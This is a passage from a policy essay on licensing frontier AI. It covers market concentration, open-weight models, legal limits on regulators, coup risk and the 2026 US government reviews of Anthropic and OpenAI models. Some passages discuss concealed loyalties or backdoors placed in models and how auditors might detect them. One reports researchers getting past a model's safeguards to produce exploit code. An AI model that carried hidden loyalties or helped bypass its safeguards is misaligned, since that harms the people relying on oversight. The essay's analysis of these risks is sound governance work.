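The effect was small and mostly short-lived. An HHI of 171 is still very low, and both measures had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although a later version of *Privacy & Market Concentration* reports that the impact lasted among advertising suppliers. The recovery may not be a good guide to licensing, however. Regulators issued no fines to website suppliers in 2018, and Johnson and colleagues think that websites gradually stopped expecting any. Sites in countries with lax regulators had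 returned to their old number of suppliers by July, while sites in countries with strict ones took until the end of the year. Customers would have less reason to stop expecting enforcement if a licensor regularly blocked products.

### How far the comparison with medicines holds

Drug approval, the model Marcus recommended to the Senate in 2023, is closer to most AI proposals than airline licensing is. The authority can veto a product, but it decides based on tests of that product, not on how many companies are already in the market. Carpenter and Ezell examine which conditions make this work for medicines and whether frontier AI meets them.

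| What approval depends on | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product that the authority can identify | A molecule that stays the same | A model that its developer and others can keep modifying |
| Companies that the authority knows | A large but manageable number | A few well-known developers, though cheaper training could add many more |
| Tests that measure the risk | Trials that look for known kinds of harm, often in large samples | Few established signs of catastrophic risk |
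| Development that others can observe | Registered trials, and insurers that rarely pay for unapproved drugs | Large training runs that computing suppliers can detect, but smaller or foreign ones that they may miss |

The comparison holds best for the largest developers. Their training runs are expensive and hard to hide, and they have the staff to deal with a regulator. It is weakest on testing. If nobody agrees which tests show that a model is safe, a developer can't easily predict how much testing the licensor will require or whether the model will pass. Established developers would probably cope with this uncertainty better than new entrants, because they have more money and more contact with the licensor.

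A drug company can also afford expensive trials because a patent then protects its product for years. An AI model usually keeps its lead for only months, so its developer would find it harder to recover the same testing costs, unless the licence also slowed competitors.

Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that approval itself depends on an oligopoly, since an authority can observe and test the work of a few companies much more easily than that of hundreds. If so, the licensor would have its own reason to want a small market, even if no company lobbied for one.

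Medicines also show that licensing can be introduced in stages. The US government could remove dangerous drugs from sale from 1906, but it began reviewing drugs before sale only in the 1930s. It required proof that they worked from 1962, by which time scientists had developed much better trials. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter AI rules first, but acknowledge that this could be a mistake if the first serious accident were catastrophic.

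### The critics and the case for a threshold

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models and give those companies even more influence over policy. Thousands of products would then depend on the same few models, so one security flaw could affect them all. They also doubt that a government could enforce a licence as training gets cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train.

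These two objections can both be right. Even if almost anyone could train a powerful model without permission, a licence could still leave the market to a few companies, because the people most likely to ignore it are criminals and hobbyists, and businesses rarely buy from either. A poorly enforced licence could therefore reduce the number of lawful sellers while doing little to contain the danger.

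A licence requirement set at any fixed level of capability would be hard to enforce because training costs keep falling. At the halving rate that Goldstein and Salib cite, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost less than $1 million in about four and a half years. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a licence would bring a delay of a few years at most. A licence that applied only to the newest and strongest models would be easier to enforce, because its threshold could rise with the frontier, but it would not restrict former frontier models once they became cheap to train.

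Wheeler's objection is partly about what happens after the authority grants a licence. He writes for Brookings that broadcasting licences originally required holders to promote competition and a diversity of voices, and that the industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed. Yet the FCC oversees more than three million licences, including those of amateur radio operators, so licensing doesn't always mean few holders.

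The main reply to these critics is that licensing can exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of rules only for developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a high threshold would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards concentration. In the free-entry example, f would then be zero in the smaller market, which would keep its nine developers. At the frontier, a $100 million licence would cost too little to drive any developer out.

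This is a good answer if complying costs much less than training, but nobody yet knows what a frontier licence would cost. It also covers only the direct cost. A long delay or a real risk of refusal could still keep a fourth developer out of the frontier market, as the example showed, and a threshold does not reduce either for companies above it.

A threshold can also protect the leaders from companies just below it. Suppose a developer spends $950 million a year and wants to spend $1.05 billion to catch up with the leaders. Crossing a $1 billion threshold would require a licence that costs $100 million, so $100 million of extra research would cost the developer $200 million. It might decide to stay below the threshold. Start-ups would be exempt, but the leaders would face fewer serious challengers.

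Wheeler's alternative has a similar problem. He wants a specialised agency to enforce standards for everyone who offers AI, and compares them with the FCC's limits on radio signals, which even a talking Tickle Me Elmo doll had to meet. Companies would not have to compete for a few licences, but meeting the standards would cost money, including for small companies that a licence with a high threshold would exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same criticism of rules on how people use AI. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

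### Open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models are the hardest case for any licence. A threshold that exempts them leaves powerful models outside the system, but one that includes them may impose requirements they can't meet. Smith, who favours licensing, suggests that developers should have to monitor how people use a model after its release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see what they do with it or take it back if the licensor later withdraws approval.

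It is also unclear who should hold the licence. Thousands of people may modify an open-weight model, and any of them might make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell note that those who deploy such a model usually have less expertise and money than its developer, and are harder for a regulator to observe. If each of them needed approval, most would probably give up. If only the original developer needed it, others could change the model the day after it was approved.

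Excluding open-weight models could raise prices even if the number of companies selling closed ones stayed the same. Suppose four companies sell frontier models and their most eager customer would pay $10 above cost. A free model does work worth $6 to every customer, so nobody will pay more than $4 above cost for a frontier model. In the Cournot model, the four sellers then charge a fifth of that, or $0.80 above cost. If a licence keeps new open-weight models off the market and the existing one becomes so outdated that it is worth only $3, the sellers can charge $1.40 above cost. Their margin has risen by 75%, but an HHI calculated for closed models alone is still 2,500.

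A national licence would also hurt American open-weight developers more than foreign ones. An American developer would need permission to release its model, while a Chinese one could publish a similar model from abroad. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to host the foreign model, but people could still run it on their own machines.

Exempting open-weight models would preserve the downward pressure they put on prices, but it would also make it easy to release dangerous models without a licence. Wheeler considers open models good for competition but finds it frightening that people could modify them for harmful purposes. The right choice depends on how dangerous the strongest open models are. An exemption would add almost no risk for the public if they can do little harm, but lower prices would be a poor reason to release a model that could help someone build a biological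 weapon.

### Designs that do less harm to competition

A licence does less harm to competition if it exempts most companies that pose little risk. Thresholds based on a model's training often fail to exempt them. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As computing got cheaper, that threshold would have covered more ordinary developers, so legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The threshold could also have missed dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

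Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the licensing threshold on what a developer spends, partly because a company's budget changes less from month to month than the way it trains models. The licensor also wouldn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer might split itself into several companies to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The more serious weakness is that a company with a modest budget may eventually be able to build something dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough in that case.

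Tiers could soften the jump at the threshold. If each developer paid 2% of its entry cost for a licence, instead of a fixed $100 million, a frontier developer in the free-entry example would pay $80 million and a developer in the smaller market would pay $2 million. The formula then gives four developers at the frontier and nine in the smaller market, the same as with no licence. Fees are easy to scale in this way, but safety tests are harder, because a dangerous model needs the same testing however little money its developer has.

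Politicians may be willing to help smaller companies, as they did in the 2018 law on bank stress tests. Stigler noted that small firms often have more influence over political decisions than over the market. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest 3.8%. Such help can also keep inefficient companies in business.

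The licensor could also save developers time and money. A binding deadline would limit the cost of delay, and published tests would let a newcomer check its chances before spending billions. Smith warns that sprawling, overly complex rules could keep a handful of companies dominant. He wants the licensor to have its own experts and computing resources. If it used them to run the required tests at public expense, small developers would pay less.

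Public computing power would also help, by lowering the cost of training. The number of developers in the free-entry example depends only on K + f, so giving each developer $1 billion of computing power would cancel out a $1 billion licence. That would cost the government $4 billion for four frontier developers. Cancelling out the $100 million licence in the smaller market would cost $900 million for nine developers. The $900 million programme would preserve three developers and the $4 billion programme only one, so public computing power is probably a better way to protect competition behind the frontier than at it.

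## What licensing does to control over frontier AI

Without a licence requirement, a frontier developer's leaders decide which models to train, when to release them and who may use them. Licensing gives government officials a say in at least one of those decisions. Its effect on political power therefore depends on whom those officials answer to and who can overrule them, neither of which has much to do with the licence's cost.

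A company leader, a head of government, or the two working together might abuse control over frontier AI. Licensing mainly constrains the company leader. It can make a head of government more powerful, because heads of government often appoint the licensor.

### Who gains power over whom

| Effect of licensing | Company leader | Head of government | The two in league |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensor gets a veto | Can't go ahead with a covered model alone | Gains a hold over every covered developer if the licensor takes his orders | Can keep rivals out |
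| The licence has conditions | Must accept limits on how the company uses its models | Can demand obedient models or early access | Can write conditions that only the ally meets |
| Developers must disclose what they have | Finds it harder to hide a strong model | May learn about new capabilities before anyone else outside the company | Face little scrutiny if only the government sees the reports |
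| Fewer organisations have the capability | Has fewer rivals who could match it | Has fewer companies to put pressure on | Have fewer outsiders to fear |
| Licensor and developer depend on each other | Needs permission, but has expertise the licensor lacks | Can withhold permission, but needs the company's models | Have more to offer each other |

All three bills before Congress in December 2026 would place the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim and colleagues. The president can dismiss the head of that department. A president who wanted to block a critic's model would need only a few cooperative officials, who could leave the application unanswered rather than refuse it.

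Licence conditions can work for or against the public, and officials could describe either kind as a safety measure. If a licence requires several managers to approve each large training run, a chief executive can't secretly order one alone. But if it requires models to obey every government instruction, the head of government gets an obedient AI workforce that would make a coup easier.

Disclosure makes secrecy riskier for a company's leaders, because they would have to lie to the authorities and some of their employees would know it. But if the reports go only to the government, its head can also learn from them which developer would be most useful to him. Forethought proposes also sharing the information with legislators from every major party, independent auditors and many of the developer's employees. A president and a chief executive would then have to deceive all of them to hide a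 model.

Licensing may also leave fewer developers to check one another's models. Forethought is especially worried about a single national project, whose staff would know far more than any outside auditor about how to hide a loyalty in a model. An audit that relied on the project's own AI might be worthless. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies the separation of powers to AI, similarly warns that too much central authority creates a single point of failure.

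Mutual dependence can be a check if the company and the government distrust each other. Forethought recommends contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous projects. But the vetoes offer no protection if both sides agree to a project, and regular contact makes agreement more likely. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that regulators often come to share a company's view without any corruption, because they deal with its staff constantly and rely on their expertise.

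### Models that never reach the public

A licence that covers only public release does little to stop a leader who wants a model for himself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that AI rules often follow product-safety law, which assumes that danger begins when a product reaches the market. A developer might use an unreleased model to study its users' private behaviour, or to decide which posts they see, without triggering such a rule. Some rules also exempt research without saying where it ends, which is especially unclear when a developer uses one model to build the next.

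Refusing a release licence can create exclusive access to a model. If the licensor forbids a model's release because it is too good at hacking, criminals can't buy it, but the developer's staff can still use it. A head of government who reads the test results also learns which developer to ask for a private copy. A release licence is therefore better at restraining a careless company leader than one who wants power.

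A licence could cover training instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight may train potentially risky models. They would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security and share their safety test results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not carry out a very large training run without a digital licence from an authority.

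These licences would make it much harder to build a secret model, but they would also give the licensor more power. An official who blocks a finished model has to explain what is wrong with it, but if he blocks a training run, nobody can know what the model would have been like, so a political motive is easier to hide. The more of a company's work a licence covers, the more important it is to limit the licensor's discretion.

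### Two licences that cost the same

Two invented licences show how much that discretion matters. Each costs a frontier developer $100 million and normally takes two weeks to get. Under one, the discretionary licence, officials whom the president can dismiss apply unpublished criteria, with no deadline and no appeal. Under the other, the rule-bound licence, an independent body applies published standards and must decide within 30 days, and a court must rule on any refusal within another 30 days.

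If officials approve every safe model, the two licences have the same effect on the market. In the free-entry example from the previous section, both result in four frontier developers, an HHI of 2,500 and the same prices.

Suppose a president's aide asks a developer to stop its model from answering questions about a corruption scandal, and hints that the developer's next licence depends on agreeing. The developer expects that agreeing would eventually cost it $1 billion in lost business as customers leave. In the example, a frontier model earns $4.4 billion over a year, or about $12 million a day.

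Under the discretionary licence, officials can delay the model until it is obsolete. The developer could lose the whole $4.4 billion, so it does what the aide wants. Under the rule-bound licence, officials can hold up a safe model for at most 60 days, which is 46 days longer than usual. The developer would lose about $550 million from that delay, so it refuses the aide.

Under the rule-bound licence, the developer might still give in to pressure and agree to a favour that cost it only $400 million. If the court had to rule within ten days instead of 30, the most the developer could lose by refusing would fall to about $310 million, so it would turn down that favour too. The officials would also have to give a judge a believable reason for rejecting the model, which may deter them from trying.

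By contrast, exempting small firms in the previous section's smaller market keeps nine developers in business instead of six, but it doesn't change what officials can threaten to do to a frontier developer.

| Licence | Frontier developers | Developers in the smaller market | Price above cost in the smaller market, as a share of a − c | Most a frontier developer can lose by refusing a favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
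| Discretionary, no exemption | 4 | 6 | 14% | $4.4bn |
| Rule-bound, no exemption | 4 | 6 | 14% | $550m |
| Discretionary, small firms exempt | 4 | 9 | 10% | $4.4bn |
| Rule-bound, small firms exempt | 4 | 9 | 10% | $550m |

Real licences wouldn't separate the two effects so neatly. Investors might avoid a developer that officials could ruin at will, so the discretionary licence could also reduce competition. The exemption might also have some political value, because an opposition newspaper could turn to a small developer that officials had no power to block, although that developer's model would be weaker.

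### Legal limits on the licensor

American law already contains most of the features of the rule-bound licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how courts would probably treat a rule that required approval before a developer trained or released a model. If the First Amendment protects AI models as speech, such a rule is a prior restraint, meaning that people need permission before they speak. Courts allow a licensing scheme of this kind only if it has four safeguards:

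- Clear standards for approval and refusal, so that a developer can show when an official has used some other reason.
- A prompt decision, so that officials can't block a model by ignoring the application.
- Judicial review, so that someone outside the agency can overturn a refusal.
- A burden on the government to justify a refusal, so that the developer wins if officials have no evidence.

Requiring the licensor to prove that a model is dangerous is the safeguard most likely to weaken control over company leaders. Few established tests can show that an AI model is dangerous, so the licensor might often lose in court. In drug approval, by contrast, the company has to show that its product is safe. A compromise would be to make the developer run published tests, and then require the licensor to explain why the results justify a refusal.

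Developers can't be sure of getting these safeguards from the courts. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Courts also don't require the safeguards if a rule regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of what the speech says. It would be safer for Congress to write all four safeguards into the licensing law.

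Withdrawing a licence also raises due process issues. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI developer may also be entitled to a hearing before it loses its licence. In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing, as it does when it seizes diseased food. A president could falsely claim that a critic's model posed an emergency, so the law should guarantee a hearing soon afterwards.

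Mark and Scher also suggest licences that lapse unless the government renews them, so that no developer has a permanent right to one. Such licences make it easier for the government to stop a reckless company, but also to punish one that criticises it. An official who would need a hearing to withdraw a licence could let it expire without one. The four safeguards should therefore apply to renewals too.

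A president can't easily create such a licence alone. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher find that no agency currently has the authority to license AI models in general, so Congress would have to set the terms.

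But they also want Congress to let the licensor skip some of the usual steps in making rules. White House review can take up to 90 days before the public comments on a rule and another 90 afterwards, and the comment period itself usually lasts 30 to 60 days. Approval to collect information from developers can take a further 208 days, and by then the rule might be out of date.

The two proposed shortcuts would affect political power differently. Skipping public comment would make it easier to slip in a standard that only one company could meet. Skipping White House review would speed up the rules and remove one of the president's ways of influencing them, which makes it the better shortcut.

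### Registration and competing regulators

The safeguards above limit how a licensor uses its discretion. Another approach is to give the licensor less discretion. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments should start by registering frontier models, because they can't sensibly regulate a technology they know only from what companies choose to tell them.

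Under a plan that she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, a developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, how it had tested the model and what it knew about the risks. Because the model wouldn't have to pass any test, officials would have no grounds for rejecting a complete and honest registration, even if they disliked the company.

The plan still gives the government a veto. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly stop sales by suspending a model's registration. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" for responding to newly discovered dangers. A head of government could also use it against a critic, unless suspensions had the same safeguards as refusals. Only the government would see the disclosures, which protects trade secrets but leaves the public dependent on officials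 to act on what they learn.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also developed a plan for competing private regulators. The government would set goals for regulation, such as ensuring that a model doesn't make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out the detailed requirements, and each developer would have to choose a regulator. A regulator that failed to achieve the goals could lose its licence and all its customers.

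Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that met a private regulator's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. He fears that a single government regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" where teachers, lawyers, doctors and other groups could lobby to hold back AI that threatened their work. In his plan, a commission with members from several agencies and appointees of Congress and the president would license the private regulators but could not make broad rules.

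Private regulators would make it harder for a president to punish one developer, but only if developers share regulators. If the commission withdrew a regulator's licence, every developer that regulator had certified would lose its legal protection, so a president who attacked a critic this way might also hurt an ally. With four frontier developers and four regulators, each developer might have its own regulator.

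A small market also makes private regulators more dependent on the companies they inspect. A regulator with two frontier customers could lose half its frontier income if one of them left. Hadfield answers that the regulator would lose everything if the government caught it being lax. That threat is strong when results are easy to measure, as with self-driving car accidents, but much weaker for a concealed loyalty, which might cause no visible harm until someone used it.

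To prevent political interference, Ball would limit the commission to physical harm and property damage. That limit would also stop it from asking whether a chief executive had too much control over a company's strongest model. And because Ball's approach is voluntary, a chief executive who wants power could decline to join.

Several public bodies could also share the licensor's power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that more than one authority might have to sign a digital licence. Suppose three bodies vote on each application, and the president has an independent 10% chance of controlling each one. If any one body can block a model, he has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of being able to block a critic's model. If any one body can approve a model, he has the same chance of being able to get an ally's dangerous model approved. If two of the three must agree,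 he needs to control two bodies to block or approve a model, and the chance falls to 2.8%.

That advantage disappears if the president appoints all three. State governments are more independent, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore stop a model that the president had approved for an ally, but it couldn't allow one he had blocked. A governor could also abuse the state's veto.

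### Safeguards aimed at power itself

Most licensing proposals are about accidents and customer misuse. To prevent a coup, a licence would also have to govern what a company's own leaders do with its models. Forethought recommends several rules that could become licence conditions.

A developer should record how its staff use its strongest models and have other people review the records. Projects that used more computing power would need approval from more people. Different teams would control different stages of development, and security measures would apply even to the most senior executives. These rules would make it harder for a chief executive to order the AI to build a secret version of itself loyal to him.

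Independent auditors could look for concealed loyalties in the model, its training data, the training code and the record of changes to that code. The developer could also calculate a short code from the finished model's weights, called a fingerprint, and store copies in several places. If someone tampered with the model later, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. This check would not reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the developer took the fingerprint.

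Who should have access to a model depends on what it can do. Forethought would usually make strategic advice available to everyone, including all political parties. It would give hacking abilities first to the people who protect important computer systems, and let employees and auditors use AI that can do AI research. It would restrict access to weapons research and have several parts of government oversee it. A licensor that approved models only for a few trusted users would have to make exceptions for these groups, or it would create the exclusive access that sharing with them is supposed to prevent.

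A licence can't restrain a head of government in the same way, because its conditions apply to developers. Rules for the government's own use of AI have to come from other laws or its contracts. Forethought suggests that no single person should command enough military AI to carry out a coup, and that government AI should never serve a political party. It also suggests that armies buy weapons from several suppliers that design them with different developers' models.

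A developer can also sign contracts that forbid the government to use the developer's models for repression. This gives the company a useful check on the head of government, but a licensor could refuse it a licence unless it drops the clause. A licensing law should therefore prohibit such conditions.

### Whether a government needs a licence to coerce developers

A government willing to abuse a licence could also threaten a developer with an export ban, a tax investigation or the loss of its government contracts, so licensing might seem to add little to the danger.

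Licensing adds to officials' power over developers because they can harm a developer by leaving its application unanswered. An export ban requires an order, which the company can challenge and newspapers can publish, but an unanswered application may leave no evidence of a threat. Licensing also applies to every model a developer wants to train or release, whereas a company with enough other customers can survive without government contracts.

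Existing powers are also narrower than they may look. The Defense Production Act lets a president put national defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Mark and Scher say that the Act, read generously, might also let a president make cloud companies prioritize government-approved customers. But the Act is meant to secure scarce supplies, and model weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. A president who used the Act to stop a developer from releasing a model would therefore risk losing in court.

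The objection is more convincing when companies prefer not to sue, because legal limits do little for a developer that is too afraid of the government to use them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act. Critics argued that this was improper, but nobody had challenged the order in court by the time his successor revoked it.

A rule-bound licence could protect developers from informal pressure. The law could make any model with a valid licence legal to sell and let officials block it only through the licensing process. Without such a rule, a president could threaten to withhold or revoke a licence, in addition to making all the threats already available to him.

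No legal safeguard will stop a president who ignores the courts and can get others to do the same. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it proposes, but argues that they would still make a coup less likely, because leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. Their deterrent effect is a reason to put the safeguards in the same law that creates the licence. A president who relied on an unchecked licensing power could veto a later bill to limit it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

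## What the 2026 United States model reviews changed

In June and July 2026 the US government kept two of the world's most capable AI models from the general public for about two weeks each, although it had no licensing law. It did this through an export-control order against one developer and a request to the other. Officials then wrote rules for future reviews but did not publish them.

### Executive Order 14409

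President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. About two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it had restricted because of its skill at finding security flaws. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

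The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump dropped it over fears that it would hold back innovation.

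The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. That statement covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days after the order. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim a right against the government in court.

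Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an analysis written before the action against Anthropic, points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model. News reports often described it instead as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, so it might never reach the public.

On paper, the framework doesn't even require developers to give notice, because participation is voluntary. A developer that takes part can release its model after 30 days even if officials have not finished testing it. The Brennan Center doubted that developers would feel free to do so, since they knew they might face legal and financial retaliation.

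### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners.

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

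The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which every other model the company tried could write equivalent code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. If it is right, the order withdrew a model for doing something that customers could still do with other models on the market.

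The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

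For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary legal sense before it could offer these models to foreigners. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Tunisian site Noqta (2026) reports that his letter reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

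Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised staff to work beside the government's testers and a significant amount of computing power for the testers' research.

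### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June. It gave all three versions of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, says only that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it notified officials without needing their permission. But Axios also reported that OpenAI had not expected the government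 to insist on approving each customer, which suggests that permission was required.

The administration gave the model a "green light" on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released it broadly two days later, after the public had waited 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, whose technical abilities he called impressive. But when the preview began, OpenAI had said that this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default.

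### An unpublished framework

On 17 July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House had begun deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the White House also called participation voluntary.

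The official's denial does not quite contradict CNBC's report. CNBC's sources described who gets a model early, while the official was talking about whether a company may release one. A government could decide who gets early access and still leave the release decision to the company.

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework at a White House meeting with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies had to rely on memory, Axios later reported.

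The public knows about the framework mainly from people who attended such briefings. Axios reported that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the reviews. The framework excludes open models, although officials told the industry they might add open-weight models later, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

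On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret but wanted to see the framework's standards, structure and procedures. Their economic argument was that rules known only to the largest developers could strengthen those developers' position. Their political argument was that officials could deny the public access to AI without answering for it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework and its legal basis, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The administration had still not published the framework when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*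 (2026) in mid-October.

### Whether this was de facto licensing

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, made the fullest case that the reviews amounted to licensing, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that no single step was licensing, but that together the steps let the president set the standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public could use it. Conner saw the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI accepted restrictions that no law required.

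OpenAI gave a different reason for accepting them, saying that a limited preview was the strongest path to making GPT-5.6 widely available within weeks. But this reason only makes sense if OpenAI expected more trouble from releasing the model without the government's agreement, so it supports Conner's argument more than it undermines it.

Anthropic's case might be even stronger evidence. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the export order, officials asked for the withdrawal before compelling it. Otherwise, they might have reacted only to Amazon's findings.

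Just Security's analysis suggests that developers might cooperate without any threat because leading companies can help design the rules, call themselves trusted partners and keep competitors out. The analysis calls this style of government a "Chokepoint State", in which officials control access to something everyone needs and use it to reward allies and punish enemies. This account fits the developers' early access to the draft framework, but it fits the events of June less well, when Anthropic publicly protested and OpenAI complained that the restrictions kept its best tools from customers.

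The administration defends the framework by saying that it is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy described it as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". Security is also a good argument for early reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they could help officials find dangerous flaws before the public gets a model, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

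That argument may justify requiring permission, but it doesn't show that permission wasn't required. Some critics would welcome a proper licence. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Fable the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted arbitrarily and after customers had begun using the model.

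On the available evidence, "de facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6, but it is less clear that the term describes the whole industry. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the week of GPT-5.6's broad launch, and Axios reported no government hold on either. The requirement may have applied only to the most capable models, or only to companies officials were watching closely.

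### Effects on developers, prices and market shares

The reviews had no visible effect on the number of frontier developers. Bove writes that once Fable and Mythos returned, the frontier market was the same as it had been two weeks earlier. This is weak evidence about licensing in general, since any effect on entry would appear only when companies and investors decide whether to pay for the next model.

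The 18 days also could not have changed annual market shares much. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise have had 55% of business spending on APIs in 2026, as Menlo Ventures estimates, and lost every sale to OpenAI for 18 days. Its share for the year would fall by 55 × 18/365, or 2.7 percentage points, and the HHI would fall from 4,067 to about 3,950. An arbitrary order against the largest seller can therefore make a market look less concentrated. The true effect must have been much smaller, since Anthropic kept selling its other models.

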